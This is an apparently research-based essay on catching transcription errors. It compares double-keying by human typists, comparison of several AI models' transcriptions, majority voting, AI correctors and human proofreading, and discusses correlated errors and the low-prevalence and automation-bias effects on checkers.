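The typists are equally accurate in all three rows, but mismatches fall from 493 in the first row to 410 in the last, while the errors left in the ledger nearly quadruple. A drop in mismatches is therefore not reliable evidence of better work. To estimate how many shared errors remain, someone has to check a sample of the amounts on which the typists agreed.

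### Which mistakes do two people share?

Brumfield classified 1,000 of the errors volunteers made when transcribing Missouri's death certificates for 1970 and found that no single cause dominated. Among the errors he could explain, misreading and mistyping made up slightly more than half. The rest came from the volunteers' minds or surroundings, such as when someone typed a word they had just heard on television.

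One volunteer typed "Nekvub Hewek" for "Melvin Jewel" because their right hand had slipped one key to the side. The chance that a second volunteer would do the same on the same certificate is negligible, so comparison catches practically all errors of this kind. (It's also an error that any reader would notice.)

Other causes of error affect everyone who reads the certificate. Volunteers wrote "Blood" for "Bland" because the middle letters were indistinct, "Lemon" for the surname "Lemmon", and "Annette" for the rarer "Annettie". Two English speakers could easily make the same substitution, and the result looks like a correct name, so shared errors are more likely to be silent than errors in general.

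The design of a form can also cause shared errors. In 121 of the 1,000 cases, the volunteer had copied from the wrong place on the certificate, mostly because the online form asked for the facts in a different order. For example, only the form put the surviving spouse straight after the parents. Brumfield recommends rearranging the form or highlighting the relevant part of the image, which would prevent such errors, including those a second volunteer would repeat.

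In a handful of cases, Brumfield checked the certificate and decided that the outvoted volunteer had been right. But he examined only entries that the process had marked as errors, so he could not count the mistakes that the first two volunteers agreed on.

Lyberg cites a more direct measurement from statistical offices, where an expert reviewed occupation codes that clerks had agreed on and judged 0.7 to 1.8% of them wrong. If two clerks each miscoded 10% of items independently, both would be wrong on only 1%, so these results suggest that when both clerks are wrong, they often choose the same code. But coding is harder than copying, and the tests relied on a single expert, who could also be mistaken.

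Double-keying also can't correct a faulty source. For its earlier index of death certificates, the Missouri archive had volunteers copy a printed index, and learned only later that about 10% of the printed entries were wrong. The volunteers typed each entry only once, which added another 4–5% in errors. A second typist would have caught most of these typing errors but would still have copied the mistakes in the printed index.

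### Three coders in 1960, two in 1970

The US Census Bureau used independent readings on a large scale to convert written answers, such as a person's occupation, into code numbers. In the 1960 census, three clerks coded each item in the system without seeing one another's work, and the majority's code was used. Lyberg explains that the three clerks can all agree, split two to one, or all differ. An item needs a further decision only if all three differ.

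The third clerk's work is often unnecessary because the first two already form a majority if they agree. In 1970 the Bureau therefore had two clerks code each item and brought in a third only when they disagreed. Sweden did the same in its 1970 census, and Missouri's procedure also works this way.

In the ledger with evenly spread errors, three full transcriptions require 30,000 readings. The sequential method requires 20,000, plus 493 for the disputed amounts, which saves 32% and produces the same majority decisions. But when the first two clerks make the same error and the third is right, three full transcriptions produce a 2–1 vote, which an office could investigate. The sequential method records only that two clerks agreed.

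A majority can also outvote the most careful person. Lyberg gives an example from coding causes of death. The instructions assign code 111 to one diagnosis, but a further instruction changes it to 123 if the certificate also lists a second diagnosis. Two clerks who stop at the first instruction will overrule a colleague who reads both, and the colleague's record will show an error. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders harm good ones this way and rejected the idea. Lyberg still thinks it must happen now and then, especially when an office issues new instructions during the work, and advises comparing clerks of roughly equal ability.

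Comparison was also slow and disruptive on paper. To keep the second clerk from seeing the first clerk's codes, offices had to mask them, copy the forms, or have clerks write on separate sheets. Supervisors also tended to discover late that a clerk's work was getting worse. Software removes most of these difficulties, but not the cost of the extra readings. Cost kept Sweden from using independent coding throughout its 1970 census.

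### The German Text Archive

Companies that sell double-keying advertise accuracy of 99.95% to 99.98%, usually based on small samples. The best public test of such figures comes from the German Text Archive, a collection of historical German books. Typists who were not native German speakers had double-keyed 175,151 of its pages. Between August 2011 and January 2012, 22 proofreaders compared 7,208 pages from 170 books with the page images. Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken report the results in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*.

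The sample contained 9.9 million characters from books printed between 1780 and 1899. To cover the collection evenly, the researchers divided it into six twenty-year periods and each period into four categories: scientific books in Fraktur, scientific books in roman type, fiction in Fraktur, and practical literature in Fraktur. For each of the resulting 24 categories, they aimed for at least 300,000 characters from at least three books.

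The proofreaders reported 2,758 problems, many of which concerned layout, markup or mistakes by the original printer. Only 830 were transcription errors, or about one every nine pages. Some required correcting more than one character, as when a typist read "nun" as "mm". Character accuracy was 99.9909%, or 91 errors per million characters. That is better than the companies advertise but below the 99.997% that a German research funder considered possible in its guidelines.

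| Period of printing | Accuracy | Errors per million characters | Range across the four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1799 | 99.9719% | 281 | 195–507 |
| 1800–1819 | 99.9858% | 142 | 49–206 |
| 1820–1839 | 99.9943% | 57 | 39–96 |
| 1840–1859 | 99.9976% | 24 | 13–45 |
| 1860–1879 | 99.9975% | 25 | 10–38 |
| 1880–1899 | 99.9966% | 34 | 7–66 |

Older books were harder to transcribe accurately, probably because the surviving copies are in worse condition and the older Fraktur types are more ornate. Overall, accuracy was almost the same for roman type (99.9918%) and Fraktur (99.9906%).

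Double-keying made errors rare, but those that remained were unevenly spread. Accuracy in single categories ranged from 99.9493% for fiction of 1780–1799 to 99.9993% for practical literature of 1880–1899. The highest figure rests on about two wrong characters in three books, so it could easily be luck. The lowest is more informative because it rests on about 150 wrong characters. That category made up 3% of the sample but contained a sixth of its 900 or so errors, and it was the only one that missed the advertised minimum of 99.95%.

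Many of the remaining errors involved letters that look alike in old type, such as u and n, b and h, r and t, or f and the long s. Both typists saw the same ambiguous shapes, so they may well have made the same mistake in many of these cases. But it isn't possible to tell from the study which errors arose this way and which arose because the typists disagreed and the wrong reading was chosen.

Some errors, which Haaf and colleagues call "false friends", turned one valid word into another. Their lists of misreadings include "gehen" (to go) for "geben" (to give), and "Luſt" (desire) for "Luft" (air). A search of the archive for "Luft" would miss the misread passage, and a search for "Luſt" would wrongly return it. The researchers say these errors happened occasionally but give no count.

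After the study, the archive compiled a list of letter sequences that almost never occur in German and searched all its texts for them. The search finds "päbstlicben", a misreading of "päbstlichen" (papal), because "cb" is so rare. It can't find "gehen" (go) in place of "geben" (give), because both are real words. It therefore misses silent errors and mostly catches ones that a reader might have noticed anyway.

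Human typists also correct mistakes in the text they copy. In one novel, the printer had set "drs Forſtes" instead of "des Forſtes" (of the forest), and the transcription had the correct word. The archive wanted the page as printed, so it counted this as an error. The models that corrected false sums made the same kind of error. Typists who don't know a language well presumably do this less often than native speakers, because they have weaker expectations about the next word.

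The 99.9909% figure counts only errors that the proofreaders noticed, so the true accuracy may be lower. Nobody planted known errors to measure how many they missed. If they caught half, there were 182 errors per million characters and the accuracy was 99.982%. Accuracy would be below 99.95% only if they missed more than four errors in five. Double-keying is therefore highly accurate on printed books even if the proofreading was fairly careless. The share of false friends is less certain, because proofreaders are probably most likely to overlook these errors.

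The study doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the second typist, because the archive had no singly typed version for comparison. The archive also gave the typists detailed guidelines and marked up sample pages of each book, which Haaf and colleagues think probably helped.

### Single and double entry in medical research

Clinical trials allow a comparison of single and double keying, because researchers have long typed patients' paper forms into databases, sometimes once and sometimes twice. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Of the 93 suitable papers, 84 remained after outliers were removed.

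| Method | Pooled field error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range of individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double entry with an adjudicator | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% | 0.04–0.33% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% | 0.02–3.58% |

Double entry roughly halved the average error rate and avoided the very high error rates found in some singly typed databases, but the formula above predicts a far greater gain. If two typists each made independent errors in 0.29% of fields, both would be wrong in fewer than one field in 100,000. The pooled error rate for double entry is 14 in 10,000 fields, more than 160 times higher.

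Arbitration alone is unlikely to explain the 0.14% error rate. The typists would disagree on about 0.58% of fields, and the adjudicator would have to get almost a quarter of those wrong. Shared misreadings of bad handwriting probably contribute. The rates also come from different studies that counted errors differently, which can change a result by a factor of two or more. Only eight of the included papers made their own comparison. Teams that typed everything twice may also have had harder forms or looked for errors more thoroughly. The halving therefore roughly describes what projects have reported, but it can't be read as the effect of adding a second typist.

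*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared single entry, double entry and automated reading on the same 398 questionnaires. The researchers randomly chose 200 Danish patients who had had a hip replacement and had filled in two questionnaires about their health. They accepted a value as correct if all three methods agreed and otherwise checked the paper form.

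| Type of field | Fields | Errors, single entry | Errors, double entry | Errors, automated reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-boxes | 21,608 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 297 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For tick-boxes, double entry and automated reading both did better than single entry, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. There were only 99 handwritten digit answers, too few to rank the methods. The automated system also paused for an operator's help whenever it flagged a reading as uncertain, which happened for 20% of the handwritten answers but no more than about 2% of the tick-box answers on any questionnaire.

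The error rates depend heavily on what counts as a field. Paulsen and colleagues counted every box separately, including empty ones, so a question with five possible answers had five fields. Counting each question as one field raises the single-entry error rate from 0.04% to 0.17%. Like the 2010 census audit, the study could not detect shared errors, such as a stray mark that both typists and the scanner misread.

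### Is a second typing worth the cost?

The clinical figures support a serious objection to double entry, which is that it removes few errors for the work involved. At the pooled rates, typing 10,000 fields a second time removes 15 errors, or about one for every 670 fields. In the Danish study, retyping 4,776 tick-box answers left seven fewer errors, which is almost the same ratio. A trial that only needs an average could reasonably spend the money on something else, such as more patients.

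But the ratio depends on how many errors the first typist makes. In the ledger with evenly spread errors, the second typing and arbitration cut errors from 200 to about ten, removing one for every 53 amounts retyped. If typing a field costs 2 cents, the second typing costs about $1 per error removed in the ledger and $13 at the clinical rates, not counting arbitration. Whether that is worth paying depends on the error, since an archive might pay $13 to correct a person's name but not $1 to correct a comma.

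Missouri's volunteers made enough errors to justify double-keying. Brumfield estimates that with single typing, about one certificate in six would contain a mistake. He assumes that when two volunteers disagreed, a single-typing project would have kept the correct version half the time. Another method gives a similar result. If 65% of pairs match completely and the volunteers work independently, each gets about 81% of certificates right and makes a mistake in nearly one in five. Brumfield had resisted Dougan's argument for double-keying for years, but after classifying the errors, he accepted that projects that require high accuracy and have enough labour need at least some double-keying or double-checking.

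Programmed checks cost less than double-keying. Software can reject a patient's age of 230 or a date of death before the date of birth as soon as someone types it. These checks are worth having, but they catch only implausible values and would accept a plausible error such as 315 dollars for Mary Holt.

Another way to save labour is to have a second volunteer review the first one's transcription instead of making a new one. *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) examined both peer review and arbitration at FamilySearch, a genealogical organisation whose volunteers index records. Review should be faster because the second volunteer mostly reads instead of typing, but seeing the first transcription can influence how they read the record.

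In a 2021 discussion on FamilySearch Community, an experienced volunteer said that one person indexed each batch and another reviewed it. If the reviewer changed 20% or more, the batch got a second review, and after three such rounds it went to FamilySearch itself. This rule sent back obviously bad work. However, a batch in which 3% of the names were wrong but plausible would pass after one review, and so would a bad batch whose reviewer noticed few of the errors. FamilySearch now uses AI to transcribe records, and volunteers check whether names, dates and places match the image.

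Brumfield suggests keeping blind double-keying but using it only for the most important fields. A wrong surname can make a death certificate impossible to find, while a wrong month of death is a smaller nuisance. If Missouri had two volunteers type four of the 21 fields and one volunteer type the rest, each certificate would need 25 entries before arbitration instead of 42. The other 17 fields would keep any silent errors the single volunteer made.

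## Can a second AI model do the work of a second typist?

Typing only a few fields twice saves money, but AI makes it cheap to read everything twice. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, report that double entry of two old registers of American doctors cost €14.70 per page. The charges for machine transcription were about €0.03 per page, not counting the work of building and checking the system. If a second model can replace the second typist, even a small archive can afford to compare two readings of every page. The procedure has four steps:

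1. Two or more models, preferably from different developers, transcribe the same image without seeing each other's text.
2. Software lines up the texts word by word, so that a word one model leaves out doesn't throw off everything after it.
3. The software flags each place where the words differ.
4. A person looks at the image there and decides what it says.

As with two typists, the comparison can't reveal an error that both models make.

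### Humphries's three-model test

Humphries tried this on the 50 English documents from the earlier test. Gemini 3 Pro had made 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting capitalization and punctuation. Humphries then had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images, and flagged every word where either differed from Gemini 3 Pro. According to Generative History, this produced 374 flags, about 4% of the text. Checking them against the images turned up 106 of the 139 errors, or 76%. The comparison missed the other 33 because all three models had made the same mistake.

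Humphries also gives figures for other combinations:

| Models compared with Gemini 3 Pro | Words flagged | Errors found | Share of the 139 errors | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 211 | 74 | 53% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 280 | 89 | 64% | 32% |
| Both | 374 | 106 | 76% | 28% |
| Both, plus GPT-5.5 | about 800 | about 121 | 87% | 15% |

With each added model, the reviewer has to check more words to find each new error. With Opus alone, the reviewer checks about three words per error found. Adding Flash requires about six more checks for each additional error, and adding GPT-5.5 requires nearly 30. Humphries thought adding GPT-5.5 was not worth the trouble. If names and amounts matter most, a project could use GPT-5.5 for those words only.

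With the two comparison models, the corrections lower the word error rate (WER) from 1.33% to 0.33%, or one wrong word in 300. The strict WER falls only from 4.42% to 3.53%, because the comparison ignored capitals and punctuation. A reviewer who gets 2% of the flags wrong would leave about seven more errors. Reviewing all 50 documents would take about an hour at ten seconds per flag.

Most false flags come from the comparison model's own mistakes, so a weak model makes a poor checker. If it gets one word in ten wrong, the reviewer has to look at about a tenth of the text. This limits the method in languages where one model is much better than the others. A developer who works with Polish handwriting told Humphries that no other company's model came close to Gemini, which left only two versions of Gemini to compare.

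About a third of the 33 missed errors were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer wrote "Mooss". Another third were page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the dispute was mostly about how to record an illegible word ("pow[er]", "pow" or "[illegible]"). The rest included three misread dates or numbers, two small insertions and five omissions. Humphries says none of the errors changed the meaning of the text. That is fair for someone reading the letters, but three wrong dates or numbers in 50 documents could matter a good deal to someone compiling a chronology or adding up accounts.

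### How far the models are from independent

Gemini 3.5 Flash has a WER of 2.58% on these documents. Humphries gives no rate for Opus 4.7, but the older Opus 4.5 had 4.38%. If the three models made errors independently at these rates, the expected number of Gemini 3 Pro's 139 errors where the other two were also wrong would be 139 × 0.0258 × 0.0438 = 0.16. The actual number was 33, about 200 times as many. Leaving out the third that involved page numbers and damaged words still gives more than 100 times the expected number.

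Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate chance from correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent), then

share of items on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, the first term comes to fewer than four words in the whole set. But Flash repeated 65 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, which implies a correlation of at least 0.33. When errors are this rare, nearly all shared errors come from the second term.

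Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false statements, against 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal judgments, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. The researchers conclude that choosing a checker from a different family brings little benefit.

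That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to transcription. Their models were wrong much more often, so chance alone produced about half of the shared errors. At the error rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors from about 71 words to 52. Humphries's figures are close to this: Pro shared 65 errors with Flash, also a Google model, and 50 with Opus. The match may be partly luck, since Opus has a different error rate, but a model from another developer seems to be the better checker.

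### Why models make the same mistakes

One reason two models can make the same error is that both tend to output probable words. A typist's finger can slip onto any of several keys, but a misspelling usually has only one likely correction. If both models change "prbolem" in the source to "problem", comparing their transcripts won't reveal the error.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this habit by altering about 5% of the characters in 1,455 clean pages of English, Chinese and Korean. They then classified the errors that 15 systems made on scrambled English words. olmOCR-2, a model specialised in documents, restored the original word in 59% of its errors, and the small general model Qwen3.5-4B did so in 27%. The share was under 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for Gemini 3 Flash, so the habit isn't inevitable. But the test used sharp modern type, and models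 may guess more on faded handwriting, where letters are harder to see.

Two typists are less likely than two AI models to make the same error, because most typists' errors are mechanical, such as hitting a neighbouring key. In research that Humphries cites, 68% of typists' errors were of this kind.

Models from different companies also seem to be growing more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards:

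| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, and so were two accurate models, even from different companies. Similar training data is a plausible but unproven reason. These percentages can't be applied to transcription, because multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong and some wrong options are tempting. Still, the trend with accuracy suggests that although better models will leave fewer errors, comparing their transcripts may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

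*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used two pairs of models to transcribe French medical directories. When the two models in a pair agreed on a field, the system accepted it, and otherwise a person decided. A final reviewer then settled any differences between the two pairs' results. Yi argued that if one model gets 8.7% of fields wrong and the other 4.4%, both will be wrong on at most 0.4%, provided their errors are independent. Sometimes they are not, because the page itself misleads every reader.

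On a test page of about 380 fields, the final text had a WER of 0.3%, with two errors. One was the name Douvillé, whose accent had printed as a faint dot. Three models dropped the accent and the fourth left out the whole entry. The other was "Taibout", which is split by a hyphen on the page and which three of the four models read as "Taitbout". Yi suggests that they misread the hyphen as a faded letter. But the word appears where the directory gives a doctor's address, and Paris has a rue Taitbout. The models may have supplied a street name from their training data, or the ground truth may be wrong.

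Yi then applied the method to 60 columns of the directories and had a person check one agreed field in each. All 60 were correct. This is weak evidence, because even if 3% of agreed fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in six. The columns were also easier than average, since Yi had discarded 150 others where the models disagreed too often or the layout was unusual.

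Two systems can also share an error because they share an input. Dahl and colleagues compared two methods of transcribing the 1921 register of doctors. One was a program that applied fixed rules to the output of a conventional text recogniser. The other, a workflow built on an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the page images but also relied on the same recognised text. The rule-based program failed to match 3,169 of the 124,167 records in the human transcription. Combining the two methods still left 2,135 unmatched, but if their failures had been independent, fewer than 200 would have remained. Some of these were not machine errors, because 459 of the human records lacked a usable name or page number.

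### Letting software settle the differences

Letting the models vote would save the reviewer's time, but in Humphries's test a majority vote could have corrected at most 57 of Gemini 3 Pro's 139 errors, the ones where Flash and Opus both rejected its word. Flash and Opus also both rejected roughly 60 words that Gemini 3 Pro had right, and the vote would have added an error wherever they agreed on a replacement for one of those words.

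*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In transcription, a person checking the page image can recognise a correct reading that a vote would reject because most models got it wrong.

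In the University of New Mexico's *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow*, Gemini and Claude each transcribe registers of the medieval Crown of Aragon, and an AI agent merges their versions without human involvement. A 300-page register takes about 12 hours and costs about $75. The researcher finds the result good enough for searching but not for quoting, and says dates in particular remain inconsistent.

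Agreement between models can also help to pick out whole transcriptions that are bad. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) proposes a score for how widely several models' outputs for an image differ. *OCR-Quality* (2025) tested the score on outputs that people had rated, using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many cases a method finds with how often its flags are right. The agreement score reached 48, against 36 to 40 for single models asked to grade the output, so disagreement was a better sign of a bad transcription than one model's opinion, though still a crude one.

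### Running the same model again

A project with access to only one good model could run it several times and compare the results. This detects readings that change between runs, but misses any error the model repeats every time. When Humphries set Gemini 3 Pro's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero, it transcribed each document almost identically in every run, so comparing the runs would have revealed almost none of its errors.

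Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), a small Qwen model that misread the same piece of text twice wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been 45.6%. Larger models also repeat their errors, though less often. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models trace paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

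*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) directly compared a second run with a second model on a task that involved clicking the right part of a computer screen. A second run of GPT-6.1 caught 17% of its misses, while a different and cheaper model caught 61% but also raised more flags. The task wasn't transcription, but the models are recent and the gap is large.

The most extreme example comes from Source Library, a project that transcribes and translates old books. It ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite three times on a page of a Hebrew manuscript of magic. All three outputs were identical, at nearly 16,000 characters, and consisted mostly of repetitive, invented text. Gemini 3 Flash returned about 550 characters, but its three readings differed, so anyone who relied on consistency would have trusted the wrong model. Comparing the lengths of the two models' outputs exposed the invented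 text immediately.

The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro also invented thousands of characters on this page, until Source Library turned on its reasoning mode and the output shrank to about 1,000. Source Library calls this a cure, but it has no correct transcription to check the output against. Flash's version describes a silver disc to hang around the neck, while Pro's describes a pottery vessel and a piece of lead, so at least one of them is still badly wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did best on Humphries's English documents with its reasoning set to the minimum.

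Instability can still be a useful warning. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, had Claude transcribe lines of medieval Latin court records twice to produce training data for a conventional recogniser. If the two versions of a line differed by more than about 5% of characters, Isom left that line out. Losing some good lines does little harm to training data, but an archive that wants every line correct would still have to find the errors that appear in both versions.

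### Asking one model to correct another

In another common arrangement, a second model receives the first transcription along with the image and returns a corrected version. Humphries found that this worked well with models such as Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models tend to introduce as many errors as they remove, and often leave the text worse.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a corrector fixes half of all wrong words but also spoils 0.7% of correct ones. If 2,000 of 10,060 words are wrong, it fixes 1,000 and spoils 56. If only 139 are wrong, it fixes about 70 and spoils 69, so the extra model and the reviewer's time leave the number of errors almost unchanged.

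The *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* shows the same pattern, although its systems worked only from the text. The best system cut the error rate on German book pages from 5.5% to 0.8%. On pages that started at 0.40%, the best result was 0.29%. One system improved more French passages than it damaged but still raised the overall error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%.

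A corrector given the first reading may keep its mistakes. In one of Isom's court cases, the conventional recogniser had misread the surname Brome as "Grome". Claude, which also had the image, corrected many other words but kept "Grome", and only a later step devoted to names fixed it. In another case, the transcription turned a dispute over "unius boviculi" (one bullock) into one over "bonorum" (goods), which is equally valid legal Latin.

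A project that already uses a corrector can treat each of the corrector's changes as a flag and have a person decide whether to accept it. This prevents the corrector from introducing new errors unseen. It doesn't help with errors the corrector left unchanged, which an independent second transcription might have exposed.

### Adding a conventional recogniser

Conventional recognisers identify characters with little or no knowledge of which words are likely, so they should share fewer errors with a language model. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the two conventional programs never restored a scrambled word. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested Ancient Greek and Arabic editions with altered characters and found that all five vision-language models strayed further from the printed text than either conventional system. A conventional recogniser might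 therefore flag "Mooss" where three language models had agreed on "Moose".

But conventional recognisers make many errors of their own. Yi tried them and found the output too noisy to compare. On English handwriting, Humphries puts the WER of Transkribus at about 20% without extra training, which would produce about 2,000 flags in the 10,060-word set instead of 374. After training on dozens of sample pages, its WER falls to 6–8%. That would still produce 600 to 800 flags, about as many as Humphries got by adding GPT-5.5. Neither Humphries nor Yi measured how many shared errors such a pairing would find.

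Printed books are more promising. The organisers of the ICDAR competition ran Tesseract, a free conventional recogniser, on German books from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. With a model trained for Fraktur type, its error rate was about 0.4% of characters, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This left competitors too little to correct, so the organisers blurred the images. At a 0.4% error rate, Tesseract would misread about one five-letter word in 50, few enough for a person to check every difference between its text and a language model's.

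## How well do people find rare errors by proofreading?

Comparing two transcriptions can't reveal the errors they share, and many projects have only one transcription. The usual remedy is to have a person read the finished text against the image and correct it, as FamilySearch's volunteers do.

Proofreading is quicker than typing the page again, but it is a different task. A typist who reaches Mary Holt's entry has to work out each digit of the amount from the ink. A proofreader who has just seen "315" in the transcription only has to decide whether the ink could be read as 315, and a 7 with a faded crossbar is easily read as a 1. Statistical offices call this dependent verification, because the checker's decision depends partly on the existing reading. Double-keying is independent verification.

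### Half the errors remain

Statistics Sweden often worked on the assumption that dependent verification misses half the errors. Lyberg reports that the office had more or less taken this kind of checking for granted until it learned of results from the US Census Bureau. In 1967 it evaluated the coding of its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that verifiers had already checked. If at least two of them chose the same code, that code counted as true, and if all three differed, an expert decided. The evaluators then compared the true codes with the clerks' original codes and with the codes after verification. For two of the items, one part of the sample gave these results:

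| Item | Codes compared | Wrong before verification | Wrong after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 1,147 | 19 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 548 | 80 | 53 | 34% |

The first percentage is very uncertain, because removing 10 of 19 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The evaluation was also a little unfair to the verifiers, because it counted their code as an error even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen the same one. The percentages are net, so each correct code that a verifier made wrong cancelled out a wrong code that a verifier fixed. Even allowing for these problems, the figures are far below 100%.

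Verification added more than 20% to the cost of the coding. Lyberg denies that the money was wasted, because people work more carefully when they know someone will check the result. The prospect of a check doesn't have this effect on an AI model.

### Who should transcribe and who should check?

If the first reader gets a share e of the items wrong and the checker has a catch rate c, and the checker introduces no new errors, then

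residual error rate = e × (1 − c)

Lyberg uses this to question a common arrangement. Suppose an office has two equally large groups of coders, with error rates of 10% and 20%, and both catch half the errors when they verify. Offices usually have the weaker group code and the better group verify, which leaves 20% × 0.5 = 10% of the codes wrong. Swapping the jobs leaves only 10% × 0.5 = 5%. Planners suggested the swap for the Swedish censuses of 1965 and 1970, but managers seemed to resist it.

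The same reasoning favours having an AI model transcribe and a person check, if the model makes fewer errors than the person. Suppose a model misreads 1% of the amounts in a ledger and a volunteer misreads 4%. If the volunteer checks the model's work and catches half the errors, 0.5% of the amounts remain wrong. If the model checked the volunteer's work instead, it would have to catch seven errors in eight to reach the same rate.

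The example assumes the checker catches the same share of errors whoever made them. Lyberg found the share fairly stable among the Swedish clerks, but a model's errors are rarer than theirs and often more plausible. If the volunteer catches only 20% of the model's errors, reading all 10,000 amounts in the ledger removes 20 errors and leaves 80. The result is still better than the volunteer's own transcription, but the volunteer has read 500 amounts for each error found.

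### Rare targets

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Kunar (2022) reviews this work in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People who rarely find anything may give up each search sooner, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses happen because people press the "nothing there" key out of habit, but the effect persists when researchers remove those cases. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses to inattention, based on an experiment in which people had to report, after one in every four searches on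 average, whether they had been thinking about the task.

Even trained people miss rare targets. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into the normal work of trained readers, the readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

Detection is even worse for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. The detection rate fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so going from one bag in 100 to one in 1,000 reduced it about as much as going from one in 10 to one in 100.

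But these experiments tested visual search, so their percentages don't give a catch rate for proofreading transcriptions. A searcher knows what the target looks like and can stop looking at any time, while a proofreader has to compare every word with the image and doesn't know what the next error will be. Even among visual searches, the rates differ greatly. Participants in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found 58% of targets when half the displays had one and 40% when a tenth did. The corresponding figures in Wolfe's experiment were 93% and 84%.

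It isn't clear how rare errors are for a proofreader, because that depends on whether each word or each page counts as a separate search. In Humphries's test of English documents, Gemini 3 Pro got only about one word in 72 wrong, but the average document had nearly three errors, so a proofreader who thinks in pages would expect to find something on most of them. The laboratory results are more worrying for a project that checks only surnames or amounts, because a checker may go through many pages without finding an error.

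### When the computer has already answered

Checkers of AI output also have to resist an answer that usually deserves their trust. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

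| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Checkers are in a similar position if their project looks at ten perfect pages before proofreading starts. The drop would probably be smaller for transcription, because rating a mammogram takes more judgement than reading a clearly written digit. Reading a faded page is more like rating a mammogram.

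Computer prompts that mark suspicious places have a related drawback. In earlier experiments that Kunar describes, people found more cancers when a prompt marked the right spot, but missed many more when the prompt was in the wrong place or absent, because they had come to rely on the prompts instead of searching. Patterson and Kunar (2024) found in *The message matters* that a plain text message beside the image had the same effect on students looking for simulated cancers. The students missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present") and appeared only as an alert. Transcription software could highlight doubtful words without marking the rest as "verified", since that label would invite the checker to skip them.

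Another option is to let people search before showing them the prompts. In Kunar's second experiment, participants who searched each mammogram first missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the prompts from the start, and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, participants could choose whether to see the prompts, and asked for them in only 34% of cases.

Other research suggests the opposite. Eye tracking by Du-Crow and colleagues suggests that people search an image less thoroughly if they expect a computer to help them afterwards. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the work over to the other. In transcription, looking first means reading the word before seeing the AI's version, which is close to typing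 it again. A project could have time to do that for surnames or amounts, but hardly for whole letters.

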